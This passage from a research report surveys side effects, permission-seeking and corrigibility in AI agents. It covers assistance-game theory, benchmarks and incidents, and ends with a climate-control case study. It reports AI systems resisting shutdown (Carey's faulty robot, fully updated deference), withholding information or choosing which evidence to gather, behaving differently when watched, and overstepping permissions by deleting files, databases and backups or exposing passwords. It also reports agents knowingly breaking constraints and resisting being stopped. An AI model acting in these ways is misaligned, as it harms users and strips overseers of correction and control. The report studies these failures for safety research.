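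Garber and colleagues prove that a robot may have an incentive to keep a person less informed, even when its goal is to serve that person's real interests. Their proof applies to a person who doesn't consider what the robot's decision to ask might reveal. The incentive arises because more information can lead such a person to make worse choices on average.

*Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, a 2019 review of Russell's book, favours a system that takes whichever action a person would rate most highly after thinking about it at length. The reviewer expects this design to survive mistakes better than one that depends on learning a person's values correctly. But a commenter replied that if such a system learned something its operator would rather it didn't know, it would have an incentive to hide that it knew.

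The robot may also be able to choose its evidence. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that an agent that learns values from evidence is selecting its future values. If its current values affect how it gathers the evidence, it has a motive to seek answers that suit them. A robot that wanted to take the short route could ask the teenager about the rug instead of the parent, or ask the parent at eight in the morning, when they are busy looking for their keys.

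A system could even change what people want. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell says that social media algorithms that maximise clicks learn to manipulate users into clicking more predictably. He suggests in Quanta that robots should learn people's "meta-preferences", meaning which ways of changing their preferences they find acceptable. An owner might accept a good argument for moving the vase but not a month of nagging. But a robot that can influence an owner's answer about the vase can probably influence the answer about nagging too.

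Designers can remove some of these opportunities. Anthropic's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's exact commands but not the agent's explanations, because the agent might use those to talk it into a bad decision. The classifier was worse at catching actions that overstepped the user's permission when Anthropic also showed it the explanations and the results of earlier commands. For a household robot, a separate program could write the question, listing the features that the plan would change but leaving out the robot's reasons. The robot might still choose when to ask, and the list would still omit any feature missing from the robot's model.

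### Fully updated deference

A robot that asks in order to learn has no reason to ask once it has learned all it can. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. It can also affect a robot that still has a lot to learn, if the robot can foresee what will happen later.

Suppose a robot considers ten accounts of human values equally likely. The best plan under each account is worth 100 if that account is true and nothing otherwise, so acting on a guess is worth 10 on average. If people switch the robot off and manage by themselves, the outcome is worth 60. The robot therefore prefers being switched off to guessing, as in the off-switch game. But if it stayed on long enough to find out which account was true, it could achieve an outcome worth 100. *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that a robot that foresees this has a reason to resist being switched off now.

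Making people's behaviour less informative wouldn't solve the problem. The robot accepts being switched off only because it expects people to do well according to the true account, and if they do, it can learn that account by watching them. If people instead do something that works fairly well under every remaining account, a more capable robot can probably find something that works better.

In an exchange with Yudkowsky published by Astral Codex Ten, Russell replies to this objection that a robot with a suitably open prior would keep acting cautiously and asking permission for as long as it could learn more. He thinks the objection applies only to a prior that rules out the truth. He adds that a small error need not matter. If maximising the machine's final estimate gave people 99.9% of the best achievable value, they would still be much better off than if they had relied on their own efforts.

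Russell also questions whether a robot should resist in order to keep observing. If observing is certain to be harmless, he sees no problem with it. If it might do harm, for example by blocking a railway line, the robot has a reason to let people decide whether it keeps observing, too.

Yudkowsky answers that a machine can stop learning before it is certain, once it expects that further evidence won't be worth gathering, and then average over its remaining uncertainty. He expects that any learning rule people can state today would leave this average far from what they value. He thinks nobody would need to switch off a machine with a perfect rule, but that a machine with a flawed rule wouldn't let people correct the flaw. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement depends on whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

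Russell's point about small errors is true as he states it, because he measures an error by how much value people lose. A designer looking at a prior can't measure it that way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot's goal was correct except for a few missing features, and the result could still be arbitrarily bad.

### Robots with a mistake in them

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examines what a robot does if its designer has made an error. At each step, a human recommends an action and the robot decides whether to follow it. A safe action is worth 1, while a risky one is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the human's preferences.

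Nine robots in ten have the correct reward function. The tenth has a sign error, so it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, and takes it whatever the human recommends. This loses 50 in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5 per case. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human would do better without the robot.

Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. Being switched off is worth 0 and the faulty robot expects at least 2 from continuing, so it ignores the switch. If the switch works automatically, the human can recommend the safe action and switch off any robot that does something else, which makes the game worth 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot causes the same loss as before if it can find a way to avoid the switch.

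Carey also tries rewarding the robot for being switched off. If the reward is large, even a robot that is working properly switches itself off. If the reward exactly matches what the robot would otherwise expect to receive, the outcome depends on trivial details. A robot that would lose slightly by avoiding shutdown doesn't interfere with the switch, but one that could gain slightly, perhaps by using the switch's parts for something else, avoids shutdown.

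These cases all involve a sign error, though Carey says that trivial changes to them would produce the same problems with a wrong prior instead. More evidence won't necessarily correct the robot, because it interprets the evidence using the same mistaken assumptions. The theorems about robots accepting correction don't apply, since they assume that the robot has drawn the right conclusions from its evidence.

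*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* similarly concludes that people can't rely on being able to correct an agent that only maximises expected reward under its beliefs. In the paper's model, the agent receives zero reward once it is switched off, some outcomes that people consider catastrophic bring a positive reward, and the agent can replace all its later rewards with a constant more than twice the highest ordinary one.

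Carey recommends a small shutdown module that designers can verify thoroughly and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The system must also have no incentive to remove the module. Carey thinks this is feasible within assistance games, but the paper doesn't provide a design. The same approach could apply to permission. A simple program that keeps the garden door closed until permission is recorded would work regardless of the robot's beliefs about cats, provided the robot couldn't reach the garden another way.

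### When the robot knows more than its owner

Even a robot with no mistakes in it may have a good reason not to ask permission. In an example from Garber and colleagues, an AI assistant has code for deleting files that its owner no longer wants. The owner knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. The four combinations of operating system and code are equally likely, and not running the code has a value of 0.

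| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the owner should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average value of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, for an average value of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Old code never does much harm, and the owner can infer from any question that the code is new.

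If the owner knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant loses nothing by always asking. Otherwise, giving the owner more information can make the assistant ask less. Garber and colleagues show this with an example in which the operating system has three versions. If the owner sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask. If the owner sees the whole number, the assistant does best to run one kind of code without asking, and the average result rises from 1 to 4/3.

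Letting the assistant send messages before it decides can have the same effect. In one case, giving the assistant one more message it could send changed it from always asking to almost never asking.

These results assume that the owner is perfectly rational, that asking carries no penalty and that the owner and the assistant interact only once. The assistant shares the owner's interests completely, so running old code without asking is better for the owner. But the owner can't easily distinguish this assistant from one with Carey's sign error, which would also act without asking. A designer who wants to be able to rely on permission might therefore accept the lower average of 1.

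In this example, though, the designer can do better than either by having the assistant say which code it has whenever it asks. The owner can then agree to the two combinations that work and refuse the others, which is worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2. This is easy when the assistant has only one fact to report. A system that knew far more than its overseer would have to leave most of what it knew out of any question short enough to read, so it would again be choosing what the overseer knew.

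### Answering for other people

An overseer who fully understands a question may still be the wrong person to answer it. Suppose the task is worth 10 to the robot's owner, and the change does 100 worth of harm to a neighbour. An owner who considers only their own interests will say yes every time, so e is 100% for changes of this kind, and a clearer question won't lower it.

The robot could ask everyone affected, but it would need a way to combine their answers. Suppose three households share a garden, and the robot asks whether to cut down a tree. The table gives three invented sets of values and the decision under each of three rules.

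| Value to each household | Majority vote | Highest total value | Veto for each household |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, −50 | Cut | Keep | Keep |
| 40, −5, −5 | Keep | Cut | Keep |
| 30, 10, −1 | Cut | Cut | Keep |

A majority can impose a large loss on one household for a small gain of its own. Adding up the values avoids this, but the robot can't learn from a yes or no how much anyone cares, and households would have a reason to exaggerate if it asked. Adding also works only if 10 means the same to each household. Russell lists comparing preferences between people as one of the open problems for his approach.

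Giving each affected person a veto fits best with leaving things alone, but it would block almost everything that affects many people. If each of 200 people independently had a 1% chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objected would be about 13%. A change to the atmosphere would affect billions.

Some objections may deserve less weight than others. Russell's list also includes the preferences of evil people and preferences about relative position, such as wanting a better garden than the neighbours. He told Quanta his gut feeling was that programmers could give harmful preferences less weight. Somebody would still have to decide which preferences were harmful, and the people who hold them would probably disagree.

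Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue for a "parliamentary approach" to aligning AI, in which imaginary delegates represent different moral views and bargain over what to do. Delegates who cared strongly about the tree could save it by giving way on something else. The approach is better suited to disagreement about principles than to finding out what a particular neighbour thinks of the tree.

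Some people can't answer a request for permission, including babies, unconscious patients and people who haven't been born. The robot should not take their silence as a yes. Doctors may ask relatives what an unconscious patient would have wanted, and a robot could similarly consult representatives. Relatives know how the patient behaved in the past, but a representative of future generations has very little evidence of what they will want. People's preferences also change, so a seven-year-old who lets a robot throw away some toys may wish at thirty that the robot had kept them.

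A designer can limit what an overseer may approve. The property rights in Bajgar and Horenovsky's proposal, for example, would let an owner allow damage to their own vase but not to a neighbour's. When the people affected can't answer, the system could let their representatives approve only changes that those people could later undo. This rule would have saved the toys, but it is too strict for emergencies. An unconscious patient may need an irreversible operation and may die without it.

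## Testing for side effects in simulation and in deployed agents

Whichever of these rules a designer chooses, someone has to check that the finished system follows them. The test needs a task, something valuable that the instructions don't mention, and a measure of harm that the system never sees. For the household robot, a tester could stand a vase behind the door, tell the robot to take the box to the study, and check afterwards whether the vase is intact. If the instructions mentioned the vase, the tester would learn only whether the robot obeys instructions. The robot also needs a safe way to do the task, such as the kitchen route, because otherwise the test would measure only whether it is willing to give up.

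### Gridworlds

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, each miniature world has two scores. The agent sees its reward, while a hidden performance function measures what the designers wanted. In the side-effects world, the agent's reward is 50 points for reaching the goal, minus 1 for every step. As in the box test of relative reachability, the shortest route wedges a box in a corner. This takes 10 points off the hidden score, and avoiding it takes two more steps.

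In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses this world, the direct route earns a total reward of 45 and a hidden score of 35, while the careful route earns 43 on both. The agent would give up only 2 points of reward by taking the careful route, but nothing in its reward indicates a reason to do so.

The hidden score also counts performance on the task, so an agent can't pass by standing still. An agent that did nothing for all 100 steps would score −100, far below one that pushed the box into the corner.

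Two standard learning agents became good at earning the visible reward but did badly on the hidden scores. The designers expected this, because neither agent was designed to be careful. They intended the worlds as a minimum check, reasoning that an algorithm that fails in a grid of at most ten by ten squares is unlikely to be safe in a house. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because each hidden score applies to only one small world.

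Another of the worlds tests whether an agent behaves differently when somebody is watching. A supervisor is present half the time, and the agent can see when. Stepping on one tile brings a punishment only if the supervisor is there. The paper compares this to diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. The same problem could affect any test in this section, because a robot that recognised the test might walk around the tester's vase and still break the one at home.

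### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) describes a larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that changes by fixed rules. A living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. The agent walks around the grid adding and removing living cells. Depending on the level, it earns three points for each new cell in a marked area or one point for each unwanted red cell it removes. Green patterns earn it nothing, but many collapse if it disturbs them, and the damage can take many steps to spread.

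To measure side effects, a program runs each level with and without the agent, then averages the arrangement of living cells over 1,000 further steps. The score is roughly the least movement needed to turn one average arrangement into the other, plus a penalty for cells that have appeared or vanished. A pattern that has shifted slightly therefore counts for less than one that has disappeared. Averaging also keeps small random differences from counting as damage.

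Wainwright and Eckersley insist that nobody should use this score in training. An agent trained to protect green cells would learn only about green cells, so the test would no longer measure whether it avoids side effects in general.

Their first agents, which were not penalized for side effects, did less damage as they learned to concentrate on their goals early in training. Further training made them more efficient but no safer. Adding a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state helped a little in levels where nothing else moved, but a larger penalty made the agents stop pursuing their goals. In levels with "spawners", which keep producing new cells at random, the penalty encouraged agents to destroy the spawners so that the grid would stay as it was. The sushi experiments found the same kind of interference when they also used the starting state as the baseline.

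Attainable utility preservation penalises changes in an agent's ability to pursue other goals. It had only been tried in small grids until Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested it in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. A neural network learned to compress the agent's view into one number, and the auxiliary goal was to make that number high. The table compares the resulting agent with one trained the same way but without the penalty.

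| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns near spawners | 111% | 39% |

In the three tasks without spawners, the agent with the simple penalty for changed cells often did less damage than the one with attainable utility preservation, but it earned less reward. Near spawners, it usually earned none. The main advantage of attainable utility preservation was therefore that the agent could still do its job while the world changed around it.

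The penalty sometimes raised the reward, which is a little odd. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty also sped up learning by acting as a hint, in which case an agent that had already learned to act optimally might not benefit. They were also surprised that one auxiliary goal worked better than four or eight, the reverse of what they had found in small grids. This result doesn't fit well with the usual argument for the method, which is that an agent able to pursue many goals can probably still pursue the right one.

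These tests used the same levels the agents had trained on, usually eight at a time. In a separate set of runs on the first task, just over half of the side effects remained with the penalty, rather than 28%, and the agents kept 98% of the reward. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, but even the worst version of the method did less damage than the agent with no penalty.

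SafeLife has billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the earlier grids, but it still leaves out much of what makes a household difficult. Its designers chose the one kind of thing that counts as valuable. Nobody owns the green cells or can answer questions about them, so SafeLife tests only the half of Russell's principle that concerns leaving things alone. The agents also damaged green patterns as they learned over millions of training steps. The penalty doesn't prevent damage during training, which would be a serious drawback for a robot learning in someone's home.

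Researchers have since adapted earlier gridworlds for language models. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* describes five gridworlds to a language-model agent without mentioning safety. The agent has to learn from experience what makes an action dangerous. The paper also rewrites the same problems as office and software tasks, including a database migration.

### Tests for language-model agents

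An agent that works on a computer is easier to test realistically than a household robot, because a program can compare every file before and after the agent runs. Early tests didn't make this comparison. ToolEmu, for instance, had GPT-4 imitate the agent's tools. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of ToolEmu's cases, but human reviewers judged only 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified to be real risks.

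*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses real commands and two hidden programs, one to check whether the agent did the task and one to check for a particular kind of damage. In one example, a user wants a script that appends a second file to a first and numbers the lines. The script should work when run several times, without adding the same lines again. The agent meets this requirement by emptying the second file after copying its contents. This produces exactly the first file the user asked for but leaves the second file empty.

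To find such cases, Chen and colleagues started with 200 ordinary tasks. A language model made a small, innocent change to each instruction and wrote a program to detect the damage that might follow. A weaker agent then tried the task. If the agent completed the task and caused the damage, the case went into a pool, which grew to 1,046 cases. Otherwise the model revised its change, up to five attempts in all. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which had written the cases, also rated them, and Chen and colleagues kept the 150 rated highest. They did not use the four agents in the table to build the test.

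| Model | Completed the task | Completed it with damage | Completed it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Average | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

Every case had already caused a weaker agent to make a mistake, so these rates don't measure how often agents do damage in ordinary work. They do show that stronger models often make the same mistakes, which a tester who looked only at the first column would miss. Some cases may also be unfair. Human reviewers judged 4 of a sample of 25 to be invalid, for example because the user might reasonably have expected the damage. Even if every run of an invalid case had been counted as damage, about 40% of all runs would still have ended in genuine damage.

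*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts any action that the user did not authorise and that changes something or reads from a sensitive location. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a directory of five files. Two are rubbish, but another is an old settings file that contains the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agent products in the example deleted it.

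Qu and colleagues checked that each scenario could distinguish a careful agent from a careless one by running it with scripted cautious, moderate and reckless behaviour. They kept a scenario only if the cautious script set off fewer alarms than the reckless one and the task could be completed without setting off any.

The full test has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. OpenHands, which by default stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product that ran it. So the product affects what an agent damages as well as how often it asks. But the overstepping rate doesn't account for whether the agent finished the task, so a product that stops often may look safer partly because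 it does less.

*SNARE* (2026), another test of the same behaviour, searched for scenarios that would provoke it and found it in 19.5% of harmless tasks. In its main example, four agents were asked only to move an old database to a new format, and all four exposed the passwords for a live system.

A request can lead an agent to do damage even when its wording seems clear. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) analyses 437 small changes of wording that led Claude 4.5 Haiku to do damage. In 77 of them, the user wanted something to stay up to date or keep working, which turned a single job into a permanent service. In another 41, a phrase such as "team can use" encouraged the agent to open access to files too widely.

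The risk of side effects also depends on the kind of task. Ji and colleagues tested agents on routine maintenance and found that they went beyond the permitted scope in 14% to 38% of runs when the task changed one self-contained thing, such as a branch or a cached file. They did so in 60% to 77% of runs when the task worked through a shared mechanism, such as traffic routing or alert rules. For example, an agent asked to silence one alert can do so by editing the rule for all alerts, but this also silences everyone else's.

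### How far the tests agree

A model that does better on one safety test may not do better on others, which matters to a developer choosing between two models. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four older benchmarks and found no sign that the rankings agreed. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0.25 for four random ones, was 0.10.

This result is less damning than it sounds because the four benchmarks test different things. One measures whether an agent will carry out a harmful request, two measure whether instructions hidden in its data can mislead it, and the last measures whether it will break rules to reach a target. A model could do well on one and badly on the rest without any of the tests being wrong. None of the four is mainly about accidental damage from ordinary tool use, and all are older than the coding tests above. The result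 is a good reason not to treat any single score as a measure of general safety, but we can't infer from it whether the newer tests agree with one another.

Li and colleagues also catalogued 40 benchmarks for agents. Of these, 24 measured only safety, so an agent that refused every task could get an excellent score. Only five used real tools on isolated computers or live systems. The more realistic benchmarks consistently reported more unsafe behaviour than simpler ones testing similar risks, which suggests that good results in a simplified world are likely to overstate an agent's safety.

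Even a realistic test can miss rare damage. An agent that does harm in 0.6% of its tasks has about a 5% chance of completing 500 tests without doing harm. If it then performed 1,000 similar tasks a day, it would do harm in about six of them.

Like the designer, the tester can't anticipate every kind of damage, and a program that looks for one kind can't detect damage that nobody thought of. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by writing the check after watching what agents do, and Ji and colleagues reduce it by treating every change outside a permitted set as a violation. The second method works well for files because a computer can list them all, but a tester in a kitchen would have to decide which things to record. Both methods could also miss a change that the agent makes and then reverses, such as making a private file public for a minute, if they checked only the final state.

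### Damage in real use

Some agents have caused damage that no benchmark was measuring. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 reported incidents and demonstrated attacks involving agents that handle files. The agent overwrote or otherwise altered something in 44% of these reports, deleted something in 39%, and leaked a secret in 17%. Agents wiped whole drives, erased users' home directories, and destroyed documents stored online. In 42% of the reports, the harm extended beyond the project the agent was working on.

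These figures show what kinds of damage people noticed, but not how often agents cause damage, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without a report. The paper also concludes that neither users nor agents can reliably recognise a command's effects on files or recover from the harmful ones. Backups help with deleted files, but nobody can undo the disclosure of a password.

In 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. As Ji and colleagues retell it, the user meant the agent to work only on a staging system, a separate copy for trying out changes, but nothing in the instruction enforced this. The agent also deleted the backups, which Qu and colleagues say were on the same storage volume. They also mention that in 2025 an agent made by Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records.

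Turner and colleagues' argument for keeping options open applies to PocketOS. A database is easy to replace while a backup exists, so deleting the backup was arguably the worse act. An impact measure that counted lost options would have penalised that deletion heavily, provided the agent's model identified the backup as the last copy.

Developers have published some of their own cases. In Anthropic's accounts of the remote branches and the stranger's cluster job, for example, the agent acted on a guess about what its user meant.

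### Failures of knowledge and failures of restraint

An agent may do damage because it doesn't know that something matters, or because it lacks restraint even after being told. Both failures can leave the same empty directory, but they need different remedies.

Failures of knowledge include mistakes of fact. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that act on false beliefs about their instructions, what they have already done, or what is on the screen. In one case, an agent had to send private messages about passwords to two colleagues. It tried to open the second colleague's message window, wrongly assumed that it had succeeded, and sent his information to the first colleague, whose name was still on the screen. More information about people's values would not have prevented this mistake.

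In other cases the agent is right about the facts but doesn't know what the user values. Qu and colleagues tested how much this matters with pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the instructions stated what the agent was authorised to do. Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of runs with the statement and 17.1% without it. Removing the statement also raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points for every model they could compare across products.

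This is encouraging for Russell's principle, since a user can often say what the agent may change and have it treat everything else as off limits. But Qu and colleagues warn that an agent told the limits no longer has to work them out. A benchmark that always states them will therefore make agents look more careful than they are with ordinary users, who rarely state them.

Agents sometimes break restrictions they know about. In tests by Huang and colleagues, agents that knew the restrictions but had an unclear goal or context broke one in about 6% to 8% of runs, compared with 95% when nobody had stated the restrictions. If those tests are typical, most violations happen because the agent doesn't know the restrictions, but agents break known restrictions too often to ignore. Some of the 6% to 8% may be misunderstandings, since an agent can read a restriction and not realise that a command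 breaks it.

Li and colleagues describe a benchmark called ODCV-Bench, which puts agents under pressure to reach a target. Some agents recognised that they were violating a constraint and carried on. In another benchmark, SafePro, models could often say what was unsafe but didn't apply this knowledge when acting as agents, and adding safety instructions reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5% to 10%. These results support Russell's reply to Brooks that a machine may well be aware of the trouble it is causing.

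An agent can also lose an instruction it was given. Language models can attend to only a limited amount of text, so an agent on a long job periodically replaces its history with a summary. If the summary leaves out "confirm before acting", the agent continues as though it had never received that instruction. Li and colleagues cite real incidents in which agents went on to take destructive actions against their users' explicit instructions and resisted attempts to stop them. To the user, the agent would seem to lack restraint, but it would have acted without access to the instruction.

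A tester can often separate these causes by running the same scenario several times. If an agent deletes the old settings file when nobody has mentioned it, the tester can ask the model in a separate session what such a file is for. If the model explains that the file may hold the only copy of some passwords, it had the knowledge but didn't use it, and if it can't say, it lacks the knowledge. The tester can then state the restriction at the beginning of one run, and in another run also repeat it just before the agent acts. If the agent deletes the file only in the run without the reminder, it has probably lost the instruction along the way. If it deletes the file in both runs, it has ignored the instruction or failed to see that it applied.

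When a failure comes from missing knowledge, the remedies from earlier steps apply. The system can infer more, ask better questions, and get users to name exactly what they want changed. Ji and colleagues found that naming the target made the largest difference. When the instruction identified the target uniquely, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were completely safe, compared with 8.6% when the description fitted several candidates and gave the agent the least information.

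More information won't stop an agent that already knows and acts anyway. Ji and colleagues suggest having the operating system intercept destructive commands, such as one that deletes a directory and its contents, and either block them or require confirmation from outside the agent. Too many confirmation requests would bring back approval fatigue, so the list of commands has to be short. A restriction that the operating system enforces still applies after the agent summarises its history, because the agent doesn't have to remember it.

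## Applying the steps to a climate-control system

Nobody has built the climate-control system in Russell's example, but researchers have designed controllers that would do part of its job. These use stratospheric aerosol injection, which means spraying fine particles, or gases that form them, into the stratosphere, a layer of air above the weather. The particles would reflect some sunlight into space, as particles from large volcanic eruptions do. POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from the UK Parliament's science office, calls this the cheapest, technically easiest and best understood way to reflect sunlight.

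Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold (2019), in *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem*, propose training an AI agent to control the particles. Once in each simulated year, the agent would decide how much to inject above each of 73 bands of latitude. Its reward for the year would be

−max over all places of [a × |change in rainfall| + b × |change in temperature|]

Both changes are relative to pre-industrial averages, and the designer sets a and b. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold describe the design but report no trained agent. Their formula is still useful, because *On the Application of Optimal Control Theory to Climate Engineering* (2017) criticizes the usual practice of stating the goals of such projects only in words. *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (2024) describes simpler controllers that regulate three numbers: the average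 global temperature, the temperature difference between the hemispheres, and the temperature difference between the equator and the poles.

### What the instructions leave out

Suppose someone tells a more capable system to lower carbon dioxide or global temperature. The table lists some features that its plans could change.

| Feature | Does the instruction settle it? | How a plan could change it |
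|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Only the global average, if the instruction mentions it | Cooling could be uneven |
| Rainfall by region | No | Aerosols could disrupt the monsoon over India |
| Ocean acidity | No | Cooling with aerosols would leave carbon dioxide to keep acidifying the sea |
| Atmospheric oxygen | No | A chemical reaction could consume it |
| Crop yields | No | Changes in heat, rain and sunlight all affect them |
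| Colour of the sky | No | Aerosols scatter light and would probably make it whiter |
| Population | No | Fewer people would produce fewer emissions |

Even the feature named in the instruction may have no agreed target. According to a lecture in Gresham College's *What will it take to stop global warming*, climate scientists in the 2000s could not agree whether to aim for 350, 450 or 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide.

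The oxygen row comes from another of Russell's examples. In GoTranscript's *Stuart Russell on AI's Future*, he imagines asking an AI to fix ocean acidification. It finds a catalytic reaction that does this very efficiently but consumes a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Pearls and Irritations' *Stealing the breath of life* puts oxygen at just under 21% of the air, falling by about four parts per million a year. At that rate, losing a quarter would take about 13,000 years.

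A designer thinking about power stations and forests would have little reason to mention oxygen. An AI using inverse reward design would not take that omission as evidence that oxygen is worthless, just as a robot using the method would not assume vases are worthless because its designer had tested it only in a house without them.

A capable system would already know that people need oxygen and want their crops to grow. But it wouldn't know how much weight to give most of the items in the table. For example, it wouldn't know how much cooling would make up for a weaker monsoon, and the answer is probably different in Delhi and Oslo.

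Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold's agent places no weight on oxygen either, but it can only release particles, so it couldn't run Russell's reaction. Limiting a system's actions can protect features that its designer forgot, but not those that the permitted actions affect, such as crop yields.

### What the present climate is evidence of

An intact vase suggests that somebody has been careful with it, but nobody chose the present climate with such care. A note in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* mentions Danny Hillis's comparison between uncontrollable AI systems and fossil-fuel corporations that maximise profit at the expense of humanity's future. If the comparison is right, a system that inferred people's values from the state of the atmosphere would partly be learning the goals of these corporations, which are themselves misaligned optimisers.

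People have made many choices that depend on the climate, such as planting crops that suit the local rainfall and building harbours at the present sea level. These choices are evidence that changing the climate would harm people, even if nobody would have picked this climate to begin with. The system could learn more about that harm from where people have put their farms than from the concentration of carbon dioxide.

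The instruction to cool the world or remove carbon dioxide is also evidence of what people want, and a method biased toward the status quo would give that evidence too little weight.

### Three baselines and three answers

POST says that the world had warmed to 1.4°C above pre-industrial levels by 2025 and is on course for about 2°C by 2050 at current emissions. The table uses these figures to show how much the departure depends on the baseline, giving it in degrees for three possible outcomes in 2050.

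| Outcome in 2050 | From pre-industrial | From 2025 | From no intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Warming held at the 2025 level | 1.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Return to pre-industrial temperature | 0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The system will favour different outcomes depending on its baseline. If it compares the world with what would have happened without it, complete success counts as the largest disturbance, and a penalty large enough to prevent drastic plans may also prevent the system from doing its task. *Kicking the Can Down the Road* (2024), which studies the effects of delaying aerosol injection, cites work showing that the choice of baseline period also affects how researchers assess the results of injection.

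Exempting temperature from the penalty would bring back the problem of the AI that paints cars pink. Rainfall and harvests depend on temperature, so the exemption would have to cover them too, and the AI would then face no penalty for causing a monsoon to fail.

Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold use the pre-industrial climate as the baseline so that the agent isn't penalised for succeeding. This baseline disadvantages anyone who has adapted to the climate since. If the agent restored the earlier climate, a farmer who had started growing wheat further north as the climate warmed would lose the crop, and the agent would earn a higher reward.

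### When stopping is the dangerous action

Doing nothing is much worse after thirty years of injections than before the first one, when it means that the world goes on warming gradually. According to *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* (Roberts, 2026), particles in the stratosphere typically last 12 to 18 months. If people stopped replacing them while carbon dioxide was still high, the warming they had been offsetting would return quickly.

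The stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on, would then favor a terrible choice. Stopping would receive no penalty because it is the baseline, but continuing would receive a large one because it would keep the world far cooler than the baseline.

In the off-switch game, switching the robot off is worth 0. That would change if the injections depended on the system, and overseers who found a fault in it might be afraid to turn it off. A designer should have a separate, simple program control the injections, so that it could continue or slowly reduce them without the AI.

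An agent has to look far enough ahead to take these effects into account. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold's agent would add up its rewards over ten simulated years, so a sudden stop in year eleven would not affect its score. Longer runs would help, but agents usually discount later rewards. At a discount of 3% a year, harm fifty years away counts about a fifth as much as harm today, and harm a century away about a twentieth as much.

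Cutting emissions can also unmask warming. Burning fossil fuels puts particles into the lower atmosphere, and Roberts roughly estimates that these particles have suppressed about 0.5°C of warming. The particles fall out within days to weeks, so a system that closed every coal plant at once would be right that this cuts carbon dioxide emissions, but it could still cause a jump in temperature.

### Caution about places and about facts

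The agent is cautious about where harm falls because its reward depends only on the place with the largest change. In an invented example, there are two regions, and a and b are both set to 1. Without aerosols, both regions are 1.5 degrees too warm and have normal rainfall, so each scores −1.5. With aerosols, both have the right temperature, but rainfall in the second region is off by 2 units, so the scores are 0 and −2.

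Injecting aerosols raises the average score from −1.5 to −1 but lowers the worst score from −1.5 to −2, so the agent would not inject them. The difference between the average and the worst score matters because POST reports that some forms of reflecting sunlight might reduce climate risk globally while increasing it regionally. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold cite simulations in which careless injection seriously harmed the climates of India and West Africa.

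The rule works rather like giving every place a veto, and it has the same drawbacks. It divides the world into 7,008 grid cells and counts a cell of empty ocean as much as one containing a large city. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold suggest that more advanced versions could weight cells by population and by how well a place can cope. Choosing those weights would require a judgement about human values, which the simple formula leaves out.

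Being careful about regions does not reduce uncertainty about the physics. Roberts's interview with Dakota Gruener, who runs the research organisation Reflective, mentions a factor-of-two disagreement about basic aerosol physics. People can't settle that by stating their preferences. *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir, 2026) argues that any decision would need better measurement tools, and that engineered particles could help build them.

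Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, which avoids events that have never happened, would also struggle with this decision. Large-scale injection has never happened, and neither has a world with eight billion people and 2°C of warming. The agent would defer to its mentor, who would have no experience of either.

### Who could say yes

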